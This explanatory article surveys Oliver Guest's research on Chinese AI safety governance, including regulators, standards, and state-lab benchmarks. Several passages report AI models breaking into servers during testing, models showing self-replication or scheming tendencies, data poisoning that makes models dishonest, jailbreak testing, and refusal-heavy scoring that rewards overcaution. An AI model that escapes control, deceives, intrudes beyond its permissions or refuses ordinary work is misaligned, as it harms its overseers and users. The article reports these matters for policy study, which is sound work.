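# Oliver Guest on China's AI Safety and Governance Landscape

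## Who Oliver Guest is and how he studies Chinese AI policy

Oliver Guest is a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) who studies how Chinese institutions deal with severe risks from artificial intelligence. In most of his work on China, he asks whether anyone with official standing there is doing anything about catastrophic AI risk, meaning harm on a very large scale, such as from an AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon or one that humans can no longer control. His shortest answer is *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, written with Karson Elmgren and Scott Singer and published in the online publication AI Frontiers in October 2025. They saw promising signs, above all that one state-backed laboratory had begun to test AI models for dangerous abilities. But they judged safety a lower priority than AI development and economic growth, and wrote that China's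 new national AI safety body had "so far taken little substantive action" against risks of global scale.

### Career and publications

Oliver Guest is a researcher on the International Strategy team at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), which describes itself as a nonpartisan think tank. He works on China's international engagement and technology policy, according to his IAPS biography. His IAPS papers from 2023 and early 2024 list him as a research analyst. He studied modern languages at Cambridge and then took a master's degree in security studies, with a focus on emerging technologies, at the Institute for Peace Research and Security Policy in Germany.

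He is also an affiliate of the Safe AI Forum. This nonprofit runs the International Dialogues on AI Safety, as its former host FAR.AI explained in *Safe AI Forum Spins Out From FAR.AI* (2025). The dialogues bring together AI experts, mostly Chinese and Western, who publish joint statements about extreme risks. The affiliation is relevant because Guest and his co-authors cite these statements as evidence that senior Chinese scientists are worried.

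IAPS's research database files eleven items under his name. These are the publications that matter most for his work on China:

- October 2023: *International AI safety dialogues*, with Michael Aird and Fynn Heide
- May 2024: *Topics for track IIs*, with Zoe Williams
- October 2024: *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, with Renan Araujo and Kristina Fort
- October 2024: *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, with Karson Elmgren
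- Autumn 2024: *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, with Sumaya Nur Adan and Renan Araujo
- June 2025: *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, with Scott Singer and Karson Elmgren, for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace
- October 2025: *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, with Elmgren and Singer

*Bridging the Artificial Intelligence Governance Gap*, which IAPS also lists, compares US and Chinese policy. It found that the two countries differ in the focus of their domestic rules, the principles behind those rules and their approach to international governance.

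The two earliest papers on the list show why he wanted to know whom to talk to in China. Both are about "track II" diplomacy, unofficial meetings where participants speak for themselves, not their governments. Guest and colleagues argued that such meetings were especially valuable between Americans and Chinese, because their countries lead in AI but have too poor a relationship for cooperation on safety to arise by default. Guest and Williams then worked out what participants could discuss without spreading dangerous know-how or revealing how capable a country's systems were.

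### What an AI safety institute does

An organiser still needs to decide which institutions to approach. Guest's standard for choosing them was the AI safety institute (AISI), a government-backed body that works on reducing AI risks. The UK and the US announced the first two in November 2023, and Japan followed in February 2024. Araujo and colleagues call these three the "first wave". All three are part of government, rely on technical experts and work only on the safety of advanced AI, while other agencies handle the rest of AI policy.

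First-wave institutes also lack regulatory powers. They cannot keep a product off the market, and they have to negotiate with companies for access to their models. Araujo and colleagues suspect that being part of government helps in these negotiations, since a company that refuses access may face tougher enforcement later.

They sort the institutes' work into three core functions, the first of which is technical research. Much of this research consists of safety evaluations, which test whether an AI system has dangerous capabilities or a tendency to use them. The UK institute's early tests covered whether models could help with cyber attacks, supply expert-level knowledge of chemistry and biology, or take sequences of actions on their own that humans might struggle to control. The testers tried to get around the models' safeguards too. The institute also worked on "safety cases", which are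 structured arguments that a system is safe in a particular setting.

The second function is setting standards, which means turning what an institute has learned into guidelines for industry and government. The US institute did this in July 2024 with draft guidance on preventing the misuse of powerful models. Evaluations matter here too, because a rule about dangerous capabilities is of little use without an agreed way to measure them.

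The remaining function is cooperation with domestic companies and academics, and with other governments. Tests help here too, by giving officials in different countries a shared language for discussing risk. By autumn 2024, several institutes had signed bilateral agreements, and an international network was about to hold its first meeting.

The three first-wave institutes were more limited in practice than this scheme suggests. By October 2024, only the British one had published significant work on concrete evaluations. The American one had about a dozen staff and $10 million, and the Japanese one had announced that it would do no research and development of its own. So a Chinese organisation did not need a large testing programme to look comparable. The British body has since been renamed the AI Security Institute, and in June 2025 the US Department of Commerce rebranded its institute as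 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which according to Singer and colleagues kept many of the old core functions.

### How Elmgren and Guest searched

In October 2024 seven jurisdictions had an AISI or something similar, but China did not. An academic had announced a "Chinese AI Safety Network", but Araujo and colleagues saw little government involvement in it and noted that it had no Chinese-language website. Elmgren and Guest therefore looked for existing Chinese institutions that had government links and did similar work to an AISI, which they called AISI counterparts. They compared these institutions with the UK and US AISIs in particular, because those two came first, had described their plans in unusual detail and had similar structures.

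They began with English-language reporting. They read the publications of Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organisation, then a series on Chinese AI governance by Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, and finally the chapter on generative AI in *High Wire*, Angela Zhang's book about how China regulates its big technology companies. In each they noted every institution that ran safety evaluations or carried out one of the three core functions. This is a sensible place to start, though it misses whatever those few authors overlooked.

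Elmgren and Guest next searched in Mandarin, using Google and the Chinese search engine Sogou. They entered two possible translations of "AI Safety Institute", then combined the Mandarin for "AI safety" (人工智能安全) with words for each function: five terms for testing, evaluation or assessment, the word for standards, and terms for international cooperation and diplomacy. When they found an organisation, they searched for its name with the same terms to see what else it had done.

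Finally, Elmgren and Guest searched government websites using the same terms, and checked the articles they found for further organisations and activities. This step could turn up an organisation that foreign analysts had never written about, provided that an official had mentioned it online.

An institution then had to perform at least one core function of an AISI and be part of the Chinese government or closely linked to it. If that function was not most of what the organisation or its relevant unit did, Elmgren and Guest wanted more than one sign of engagement, such as several publications or project announcements. They required the government connection, reasoning that bodies with such links are more likely to influence policy and are more natural partners for a foreign government institute.

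Applying the tests still took judgement. The Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University in Beijing had run a long series of unofficial US–China talks about AI, but it got no entry because AI is not its main subject. TC260, the cybersecurity committee of China's national standards body, got an entry even though it also covers far more than AI. Both decisions are defensible, since TC260 writes AI safety standards and the Tsinghua centre shares many staff with an institute that made the list. But another pair of researchers applying the same tests could easily produce a slightly different list. Elmgren and Guest recommended five institutions, from a ministry think tank to a university institute, and warned readers not to take a recommendation as blanket approval of working with an institution.

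The government test excludes most university research on AI safety and most of what Chinese companies do, unless the group is unusually close to policymakers. Elmgren and Guest refer readers to Concordia AI's databases for that work. They also leave out bodies that fund safety research without doing any, such as the National Natural Science Foundation of China. The boundary is blurry, since the Communist Party has extensive control over universities and the state has considerable influence over business. Still, readers who use the paper to judge how much safety research happens in China will underestimate the total.

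The first test also has a weakness. It measures visible activity, so a project announcement counts as a sign of engagement whether or not anything useful came of the project. Singer and colleagues later acknowledged part of this problem, writing that the quality and nature of some Chinese safety evaluations are unclear.

### What interviews added

The Carnegie paper required a different method because very little public reporting existed on its subject, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA). CnAISDA is a network of existing institutions launched in February 2025 as China's counterpart to foreign AISIs. Singer and colleagues drew on "dozens of interviews" and surveyed hundreds of Chinese-language media reports and party documents.

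The 2024 search could show that an institution existed and what it had published. The 2025 paper tries to explain how an institution came about and why the leadership supported it, which is hard to learn from official documents. For example, Singer and colleagues describe the months in late 2024 when rumours of a Chinese AISI were spreading and several groups in Beijing and Shanghai appeared to be competing for the role.

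Outsiders cannot check findings from conversations as easily as the 2024 queries, which anyone with a search engine can rerun. People close to a new organisation also have an interest in making it sound important. The authors hedge accordingly, writing that party support for the association "may stem in large part" from a wish to take part in global discussions and leaving its exact relationship with the government open.

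### The trouble with translation

Both methods depend on reading Mandarin terms correctly, and several of the most important ones are ambiguous. The most problematic is *anquan* (安全), which means both "safety" and "security". English speakers who work on AI usually use "safety" when discussing harm caused by a system and "security" when discussing how to protect the system, or the country, from attackers. A Chinese document about AI *anquan* could be about either or both, and a Mandarin search for "AI safety" is also a search for "AI security". Elmgren and Guest address this by describing the kind of work each institution does and by writing "safety/security" when they translate the titles of their sources.

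Elmgren and Guest cite Sheehan's account that the party has historically used the phrase "ensure AI is safe/secure, reliable and controllable" mainly to talk about national security and sovereign control over AI, and much less about the technical safety of the systems themselves. To someone who has read about catastrophic risk in English, the phrase sounds like a technical goal that the system should work as intended and its operators should be able to correct it or switch it off. In Sheehan's reading, "controllable" refers to who is in charge of the technology, so an AI model could be controllable even if its developers had no idea how to stop it misbehaving.

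The phrase can also refer to technical safety. A document that CnAISDA presented at its launch uses nearly the same words, calling for AI that is "safe, controllable, and reliable" in a paragraph about early warning for systems that may pose catastrophic or existential risks to humans. The technical meaning is much more natural there. Because the phrase alone proves very little either way, readers have to look at which risks the surrounding text names.

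A similar problem affects *tongyong rengong zhineng* (通用人工智能). The most literal translation is "general-purpose AI", which would cover an ordinary chatbot that can handle many tasks. But the term can also mean "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), which often implies far more advanced systems. The translator's choice can therefore determine whether readers take an official sentence to be about existing chatbots or about systems that nobody has built yet. Elmgren and Guest tell the reader which translation they chose where it could mislead.

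## What party directives, regulations and standards say about catastrophic risk

Chinese AI policy often starts as a broad instruction from the Communist Party. Regulators and standards committees then turn it into duties for companies. Catastrophic risk comes up at each level, but the requirements specific enough to test companies against cover very little of it.

### The Third Plenum decision

The party's Central Committee gave its best-known instruction on AI safety at the Third Plenum, held from 15 to 18 July 2024. The party has historically used third plenums to introduce fundamental economic reforms, according to ChinaTalk's *Tech Policy at the Third Plenum*. This one produced a 50-page decision with 300 measures to be completed by 2029.

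AI safety takes up half a sentence, in which the party undertakes, in English translation, to "institute oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence". The China Media Project (2024) translates the key phrase, 人工智能安全监管制度, as an "AI safety supervision and regulation system". The phrase doesn't specify which risks the system would cover or who would run it, and *anquan* can mean safety or security, so the drafters may have meant either or both.

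The placement is a better clue. The other half of the sentence, as quoted on the Marxism Research Network's website, is about strengthening cybersecurity, and the surrounding passage deals with large threats to the public such as pandemics. The party dealt with generative AI separately, in a part of the decision about managing online content. So the drafters apparently saw AI as a possible source of public emergencies as well as unwelcome online content.

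Official commentary on the decision is mixed. An official explainer lists different risks, to jobs, privacy and international norms. But an official from Jiangsu province, writing in the party's newspaper, the *People's Daily*, called for "frontier safety technology", a term much closer to the vocabulary of people who worry about the most capable systems. A provincial official does not set national policy, so the article shows at most that the idea had reached officials outside Beijing.

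In a footnote to *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, Elmgren and Guest wrote of the promise in the party's decision that "this does not yet seem to have happened". Sheehan (2024), in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing*, judged that safety had moved up Beijing's list of priorities but remained tied to geopolitical competition and technological progress. In 2025, Singer and colleagues still saw growth as the first priority. CnAISDA appeared seven months after the plenum, but it supervises nobody and so is not the promised system.

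### The CAC's review before release

In August 2024 Zhuang Rongwen, the director of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), gave an interview about what the decision meant for the internet. According to Concordia AI's newsletter, AI Safety in China, the plans for AI were to develop China's own large models and computing power, guide the use of AI in different sectors, and maintain "bottom lines" on safety or security by developing standards.

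The CAC already had considerable power over AI by then. It began as an online censor and, through several bureaucratic reorganisations and some policy entrepreneurship, became China's leading AI regulator. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) identifies three binding regulations as the core of the Chinese system:

- The provisions on algorithmic recommendations, which officials issued at the end of 2021 and which took effect in 2022, require companies to file algorithms with the CAC and forbid them to manipulate opinion.
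- The provisions on "deep synthesis", meaning AI-generated or AI-altered media, took effect in 2023. They require real-name verification of users and labels on AI-generated content.
- The interim measures on generative AI services, also from 2023, require security assessments and adherence to "core socialist values".

Article 17 of the third of these regulations, the generative AI measures, requires providers of chatbots and similar products to carry out a security assessment and file a report under the first, which covers recommendation algorithms. Under those earlier rules, the reports go to the "internet information departments", which Elmgren and Guest take to mean the CAC and its local offices. A provider therefore has to test its model and submit it for review before offering it to the public.

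Content security has dominated this process partly because the duty to undergo an assessment falls on services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people, regardless of the model's raw capability. *Bounding the Black Box* contrasts this with the European approach, which classifies systems mainly by the harm they could do to individual rights. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (2026), a comparison of official policy texts from the US, the EU and China, found that Chinese AI governance ties security to social stability, information control and technological self-reliance.

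For catastrophic risk, the bigger gap is in the scope of the rules. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) points out that they cover public-facing providers but not research or internal applications. This scope suits censorship, because a model that nobody outside the company can use will not spread forbidden opinions, but it suits loss of control badly, because that can happen during internal testing. In 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during testing. A Chinese company running a similar internal test would not need the CAC's review first. The regulations also give Chinese authorities no way to recall copies of an openly released model that people abroad have already downloaded.

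Elmgren and Guest advise the UK and US institutes against working with the CAC. They argue that democratic institutions may be reluctant to deal with a body so central to censorship, and that dual-use technology or information shared with it would be especially likely to contribute to human rights abuses. The CAC is also a regulator, unlike the UK and US institutes.

Yet Elmgren and Guest call the CAC an important player. If China ever kept a model off the market because it could copy itself or help someone build a biological weapon, they think the CAC would probably make that decision, though they cite no case of it doing so. A regulator also needs some way to discover the danger. In August 2026, the Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI Safety Dialog* reported that in both countries the bodies that know most about testing models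 often lack authority, while those with authority lack the specialised capacity to evaluate frontier models.

### The AI Safety Governance Framework

The standards themselves come largely from TC260, where a working group covers new technologies such as AI and quantum computing.

TC260 released version 1.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework on 9 September 2024. Its stated purpose was to implement the Global AI Governance Initiative, a set of diplomatic proposals that China put forward in October 2023. That helps explain why the framework also contains advice on international cooperation through the United Nations, the G20 and the BRICS group of emerging economies. The release came less than two months after the Third Plenum, so the timing alone would suggest a response to the party's decision.

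TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) divides AI risks into two groups. The first is "inherent" risks, which come from the technology's models and algorithms, data, and systems, and include bias, poor robustness and poisoned training data. The second is risks from using AI, which TC260 sorts into cyberspace, real-world, cognitive and ethical risks.

Both of the main catastrophic risks are in the second group. Under real-world risks, TC260 warns that AI could make it much easier for non-experts to design, make and use nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Loss of control comes under ethical risks, where TC260 describes future systems that acquire resources on their own, copy themselves and try to take control from humans. This description is strikingly direct for an official standards committee, but its placement is odd, since the same category includes AI's effect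 on "traditional views on employment, fertility, and education".

The Framework is voluntary, so companies can ignore it. Elmgren and Guest compare it with the AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, and note that TC260 gives no concrete guidance on how to carry out the measures it recommends. A developer could endorse it without testing what information its model can give about pathogens. The Framework's influence would depend on later rules. SESEC, a European project that tracks Chinese standardisation, expected new Chinese standards to follow the Framework's basic elements and future AI legislation to draw on it.

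TC260 went further in version 2.0, published in September 2025. It added a governance principle on trustworthy applications and preventing loss of control, and an addendum that lists ultimate human control and value alignment among the fundamental principles for trustworthy AI. Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory, called the change a "major leap", according to China Daily. Wang's commentary on the Framework included the long-term survival of humanity among the things it is meant to protect. Wang's enthusiasm is not surprising, given the laboratory's interest in the subject, but the CAC chose to publish the commentary on its own website.

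Loss of control gained prominence in the document as TC260 became more worried about AI in general. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), TC260 replaced a brief, ambiguous reference to work with a warning about a significant decline in demand for traditional labour. It also added worries about emotional dependence on AI systems and about people losing the ability to learn and do research independently.

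### What happened to "long-term risks"

In February 2024, TC260 published guidance on testing generative AI, "Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service". This guidance matters more to companies than the Framework does, because the CAC's review depends on it. The 2023 measures require tests before release, and the guidance specifies what to test.

Most of the guidance concerns familiar problems, with specific testing processes for bias, privacy violations, copyright infringement and political control over what a model produces. But TC260 also urges companies, in the "General Principles" section, to pay attention to "long-term risks". These include systems that might deceive people, copy themselves or improve themselves, and the misuse of AI for cyber attacks or chemical or biological weapons.

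This passage has no accompanying tests. A company must check its model's answers for forbidden political content, but it can meet the testing requirements without finding out whether the model is capable of deception or could help someone make a weapon.

In May 2024 TC260 released the first draft of a national standard based on the guidance. A national standard is a more authoritative type of document, but the draft omitted the guidance's warning about long-term risks. *Chinese AISI Counterparts* is inconsistent about this sequence. Its executive summary places the warning in "an initial draft" of the guidance, which could suggest that TC260 removed it before publication. The paper's longer summary and its detailed section on TC260 correctly place the warning in the guidance published in February 2024.

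The deletion changed little in practice, since the passage had required no tests. TC260 may have removed it simply because national standards suit requirements that an assessor can check, and a general appeal to be careful is hard to check. However, TC260 could have added a test instead. The final standard, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect in November 2025.

Frontier risks have since appeared in other official documents. In early 2025 the newsletter AI Safety in China reported that national plans for technical AI standards referred to them explicitly. Later that year a key standards body released guidelines for responding to AI emergencies. These set up procedures and assigned institutional roles, but the newsletter noted that they mentioned frontier risks only briefly. The World Internet Conference, an organisation close to the CAC, also published a report that covered frontier safety in much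 more depth than its earlier publications. Yet official accounts of the conference's opening and plenary sessions barely mentioned AI, and the newsletter concluded that experts, not top political leaders, were still driving the discussion there.

### How the comparison with the United States has aged

Guest and Kevin Wei argued in *Bridging the Artificial Intelligence Governance Gap* (RAND, December 2024) that understanding how the United States and China differ on regulatory focus, principles and international governance might help them cooperate on global risks.

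The focus of American policy has changed most since the paper came out. At that time, President Biden's executive order of October 2023 still imposed safety-testing requirements on prominent AI developers, while the Chinese rules concentrated on services available to the public. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and for a while the United States did not have even a nominal federal counterpart to the CAC's mandatory review.

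The US government then moved partway back toward regulation. In April 2026 Anthropic announced a model, Mythos, that it considered too destabilising for cybersecurity to release publicly. Members of the administration began to say that some regulation might be prudent, and in June Trump signed an order providing for 30 days of voluntary oversight before a model's release, according to ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* The Asia Society describes the resulting evaluation process as classified, focused on cyber risks and incomplete. Chinese companies therefore face a compulsory review that mostly covers content, while the American review is voluntary and mostly covers one severe risk.

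The American and Chinese governments now sound more alike in one of their principles. According to Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025), the Trump administration has emphasised promoting innovation and keeping regulation from holding the industry back. Chinese leaders also put growth first. The two governments still differ on what "security" covers, since American agencies, unlike Chinese regulators, do not require chatbots to uphold an official ideology.

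The 2024 comparison of American and Chinese approaches to international AI governance is now badly out of date on the United States and somewhat out of date on China. China has traditionally preferred to work through the United Nations, and it has proposed a new World AI Cooperation Organization. In 2024 the United States was organising a network of AI safety institutes without China. Werbach (2025), in *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0*, described Washington as "aggressively dismissing global governance for AI", which he expected to increase Chinese influence in international organisations. But in September 2026 Trump and Xi agreed to set up a bilateral dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

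### AI legislation in 2026

China's binding AI regulations are administrative rules. The country still has no comprehensive AI law, though legal scholars have been trying to draft one for years. Two groups of experts wrote drafts with provisions relevant to frontier safety, including special requirements for AI systems above a certain size and exemptions for open-source AI, according to *AI Policy in China*, a talk at a FAR.AI event. One proposal that an industry alliance discussed in 2024 would have required safety assessments of "critical AI". A senior official of the National People's Congress, China's legislature, was less keen on a quick national law and suggested applying existing regulations flexibly and running local trials first.

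For a time, China took this gradual route. Legislators added a clause on AI to the Cybersecurity Law in 2025, but the clause created no new legal requirements. In March 2026, AI safety entered the country's Five-Year Plan for the first time, according to AI Safety in China's *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026). The plan sets the domestic agenda until 2030, so AI safety has a more secure place in the bureaucracy's work than half a sentence gave it in 2024.

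On 31 July 2026 a spokesperson for the National Development and Reform Commission, China's planning agency, said that the country would speed up work on an AI law, according to TMTPost's *发改委：将加快人工智能法的立法进程*. The spokesperson also celebrated Chinese models with more than a trillion parameters and said that AI should develop both quickly and steadily.

Wang Ruomeng, a deputy director of the commission's department for innovation and high technology, said on 3 November that China would accelerate AI legislation, regulate important uses and establish safety standards and ethical norms for the full life cycle of AI systems. Developers and operators would have to manage risks better and disclose safety risks, incidents and vulnerabilities. Companies would get transition periods, guidance on compliance and regulatory "sandboxes", in which they can test products under looser rules, according to ifeng's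 *中国给AI装上“安全阀”* (2026).

Wang also spoke about that year's AI safety incidents around the world. Wang said that no single company, industry or country could solve the problem alone, and that governments should work together on safety standards, risk warnings and reports of vulnerabilities, according to Eastmoney's *国家发改委：人工智能安全挑战需要各国共同面对 共研安全治理标准* (2026). In July the commission had published a plan for international cooperation on AI with a similar emphasis. Its safety section covers cyber threats, emergency response and misuse, but does not mention weapons or humans losing control (full text in Yicai's *事关人工智能，国家发展改革委，最新发布*, 2026).

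The promised standards for the full life cycle could matter a great deal for catastrophic risk, because they could cover training and internal testing, which take place before a model's public release and which existing regulations leave out. The duty to disclose incidents could also cover this period if it applied to failures inside a laboratory. Wang did not say whether the standards or the duty would extend that far. China still had no unified national law on AI as of 4 November, when Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) reported on the announcement.

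## What Chinese scientists, state laboratories and companies do about severe risks

Until China has such standards, state-backed laboratories, a ministry think tank and companies do most of its practical work on catastrophic risk. In 2024 their tests mostly checked what a chatbot would say. By 2026 the most ambitious tests also checked what a model could do, and one company had delayed releasing a model because it was too good at hacking.

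### Five institutions to approach, and one to avoid

Elmgren and Guest's main finding in *Chinese AISI Counterparts* was that several Chinese bodies already did parts of an AISI's job in 2024. The five that they recommended suited different topics:

- **CAICT**, the think tank inside the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, for evaluations. It has tested other organisations' AI systems since 2018. It also leads the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, which probably gives it a lot of influence over companies.
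- **Shanghai AI Lab**, a government-funded research institution, for technical research, evaluations and international cooperation. The last of these was a bet on the future, since Elmgren and Guest knew of no international safety work that the lab had organised.
- **TC260**, for standards, ideally through the individuals there who had worked on AI safety.
- **The Institute for AI International Governance** at Tsinghua University, for international cooperation. It does policy research, not technical work, but runs a yearly international forum, and its leaders, Xue Lan and Fu Ying, have good connections to policymakers.
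- **BAAI**, also for international cooperation. It develops large models itself, holds an AI safety forum at its annual conference and co-hosted the second of the International Dialogues on AI Safety.

The advice on BAAI is the most outdated. In March 2025 the United States put BAAI on its Entity List, which bars organisations under US jurisdiction from trading with it or transferring technology to it. Non-commercial contact is still legal, but Guest and his co-authors wrote in AI Frontiers that the boundaries were unclear for a technical subject like AI and that the listing was sure to discourage such contact.

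Peng Cheng Lab in Shenzhen, which supplies computing power to researchers, did not get a recommendation, although the views of its director, Gao Wen, make it look like an obvious candidate. Gao wrote in a party newspaper about keeping humans in control of AI, co-authored a widely cited survey of AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems act as intended), and spoke to the Politburo about AI in 2018. But the lab is also one of China's main "cyber ranges", where people practise attacking and defending computer networks, and it has a formal collaboration with the military's National University of Defense Technology. Elmgren and Guest point out that this experience might make the lab good at testing AI models for hacking ability. But a foreign institute that shared such tests with the lab could end up helping the Chinese military.

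### The 2021 paper on loss of control

Gao Wen, Huang Tiejun (BAAI's dean) and others wrote the 2021 paper "Technical Countermeasures for Security Risks of Artificial General Intelligence". Elmgren and Guest rank it among the most detailed academic papers in Mandarin to suggest that very capable AI might escape human control.

Its argument is familiar from English-language writing on the subject. First, it is hard to give a powerful system the right goal. An AI told to make people smile could stimulate their facial muscles instead of making them happy. Second, AI systems might become far more capable than humans. Third, a system might behave well only until humans can no longer switch it off. The paper takes this idea, known as the "treacherous turn", from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Together, these claims mean that developers might not notice a faulty goal until it was too late to correct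 it.

The 2021 paper proposes four main remedies:

- make AI systems easier to interpret, for instance by designing them to work more like the human brain
- standardise parts of the development process
- use evolutionary algorithms, which repeatedly select the best variants of a system, to "endow AGI with human values"
- strengthen international cooperation

The evolutionary remedy is the least convincing because somebody has to decide which variants count as having human values, and that brings back the original problem of specifying the goal.

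The authors also repeatedly tie the danger to "autonomous consciousness". They see no need to worry about AI while it is weak and controllable, but think nobody can be sure it will keep obeying once it surpasses humans in everything and becomes conscious. Elmgren and Guest contrast this with Yoshua Bengio, a prominent Western scientist who warns about loss of control but does not think it requires consciousness. The difference matters because anyone who thinks consciousness is necessary can dismiss the risk by arguing that machines will never be conscious. On Bengio's view, that argument fails because a system with a bad goal could resist correction without experiencing anything.

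The disagreement may be partly about terminology. Bengio co-authored a paper that lists "situational awareness", a model's knowledge of what it is and where it is running, as a potentially dangerous capability. Some people would call such knowledge a kind of consciousness.

### What the 2024 tests measured

CAICT's AI Safety Benchmark also had a category for "AI consciousness", which covered "anti-human inclinations" and "appeals for rights". Elmgren and Guest could not tell whether CAICT saw such outputs as signs of a hidden objective or only worried that they would mislead users. They also considered whether "rights" (权利) was a misprint for "power" (权力), since the two words sound the same in Mandarin and the infographic had other typos. "Power" would have made it a test for power-seeking, a standard worry in discussions of loss of control. They concluded that "rights" was the more likely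 reading.

The full benchmark had 400,000 questions in Chinese. In the first round, held in the first quarter of 2024, CAICT put 7,343 of them to seven Chinese language models and Meta's Llama 2. The questions fell into twelve categories, including dangerous chemicals and anti-human tendencies, as well as gender bias, pornography, personal data and corporate secrets.

CAICT gave each model two scores. The Responsibility Score was the share of questions that the model answered accurately and appropriately. The Safety Score also included questions that the model refused to answer, so the difference between the two scores is the model's refusal rate.

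An invented example shows the effect. Suppose two models each get 1,000 questions:

| Invented model | Good answers | Refusals | Bad answers | Responsibility Score | Safety Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 900 | 20 | 80 | 90% | 92% |
| B | 500 | 470 | 30 | 50% | 97% |

Model B gets the better Safety Score even though it is useless for almost half the questions. A model that refused every question would score 100%. Refusing is often right when somebody asks about dangerous chemicals, but much less often when somebody asks for help with psychological pressure, so it makes sense to read the two scores together. Outsiders could not use the scores to choose a model because CAICT published the results without naming the models.

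Neither score measures what a model can do. A model that refuses to explain how to make a poison may still be able to, and a user who gets past the refusal will get the answer. CAICT partly addressed this in August 2024 by adding "jailbreaks" and other attacks on a model's safeguards to its tests.

BAAI's testing platform, FlagEval, was further from what a foreign AISI would call safety. Several of the 17 categories in its "Safety and values" section were political, such as whether a model harmed the national image or slandered the Communist Party, and one covered "family virtues", including thrifty household management. But FlagEval also checked whether models would refuse to help with cyber attacks or crimes, which the British and American institutes would recognise as safety. It had no tests for whether a model could copy itself to other servers or otherwise escape human control. Elmgren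 and Guest knew of no AISI except the British one that was developing such tests.

Shanghai AI Lab's benchmark was closer to the foreign institutes' work. *SALAD-Bench* (2024) sorted risks into six domains, 16 tasks and 66 categories, including psychological manipulation and help with biological, chemical and cyber weapons. It also tested methods of attacking and defending a model's safeguards. Like the other two, it relied mainly on questions and answers, so it could show that a model was willing to talk about a cyber attack but not that the model could carry one out.

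### Shanghai AI Lab's tests of dangerous capabilities

The biggest change that Guest and his co-authors saw in 2025 was the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, which Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI published in July. The framework is a process for deciding how dangerous a model is and what its developer should do about it. It came out around the World AI Conference, a Shanghai event that Concordia AI's *Special Edition* described as having strong political backing.

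The framework sets "red lines" for outcomes that nobody should accept and "yellow lines" that give early warning when a model is getting close to a red line. Models below the yellow line are in the green zone and suitable for routine release with monitoring. Yellow-zone models need stronger safeguards and controlled release. Developers of red-zone models should suspend development, deployment or both.

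Assessors decide where the lines go by considering where people will use the model, who or what might cause harm with it, and which of its abilities would make that harm possible. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) applied this method to 18 models. One cyber test was designed around an attacker with some knowledge who wanted to work faster. The researchers gave each model a computer loaded with hacking tools and unrestricted internet access, then asked it to break into target systems and retrieve a hidden piece of text. This tests danger much better than a question about hacking does, because the model has to carry out the attack.

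No model crossed a red line. The results by area were:

| Risk area | Result in July 2025 |
|---|---|
| Cyber offence | No model crossed the yellow line |
| Uncontrolled AI research and development | No model crossed the yellow line |
| Self-replication | Most models green, some reasoning models yellow |
| Strategic deception and scheming | Most models green, some reasoning models yellow |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Most models yellow |
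| Biological and chemical risks | The lab could not rule out yellow for most models |
| Collusion between AI agents | No zone assigned |

In AI Frontiers, Guest and his co-authors called this work "a significant step forward". Chinese researchers had previously done little work on deception or on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. The lab's methods were now close to British and American ones, and it used Inspect, the UK institute's testing software. Guest and his co-authors still judged the Chinese work far less mature than its US and UK equivalents.

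Some of the green results are weaker than they look. For example, the experiment listed under uncontrolled AI research tested whether models pretend to share their developers' goals while pursuing others. A model could pass that test and still be very good at AI research. The lab also noticed that newer models were getting lower safety scores for cyber offence, persuasion and collusion, so the reassuring results were likely to become outdated quickly.

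In February 2026 the lab re-examined five of the seven areas with 13 newer models, in version 1.5 of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026). The Chinese models in the first round all came from DeepSeek and Alibaba. The new round included eight Chinese models from six companies, including Moonshot, ByteDance and Zhipu.

They also made the tests harder. The cyber attack benchmark grew to 32 simulated environments, and a new self-replication scenario repeatedly threatened models with termination. In the hidden-text challenges, models solved easy and medium tasks quickly but consistently failed those that needed long-term planning. The deception results were more worrying. Contaminating as little as 1–5% of a model's training data could make it dishonest about unrelated subjects.

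Liu and colleagues also tested remedies, which the 2025 report had not emphasised. One training method reduced models' opinion shifts under manipulation by up to 62%. Reminding AI agents to be safe gave only superficial protection against bad habits they picked up while working. The five areas did not include biological and chemical risks, where the 2025 results had been least conclusive.

Also in February 2026, Zeng Yi's Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance and its partners published a frontier-risk benchmark. *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents it as a framework for both evaluation and governance. Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI released version 2.0 of their own framework in July.

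### What the companies promised

These tests do not oblige developers to do anything, and the closest thing to an obligation is a set of voluntary pledges. In December 2024 CAICT's industry alliance published safety commitments from 17 major Chinese AI companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent. They closely resembled the Frontier AI Safety Commitments that developers from around the world made at the Seoul AI Summit earlier that year.

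Companies restated the pledges at the World AI Conference in July 2025, this time under CnAISDA, with slightly more emphasis on frontier risks and international cooperation. DeepSeek was missing, an absence that AI Frontiers called conspicuous but did not explain. The company may have had motives unrelated to safety.

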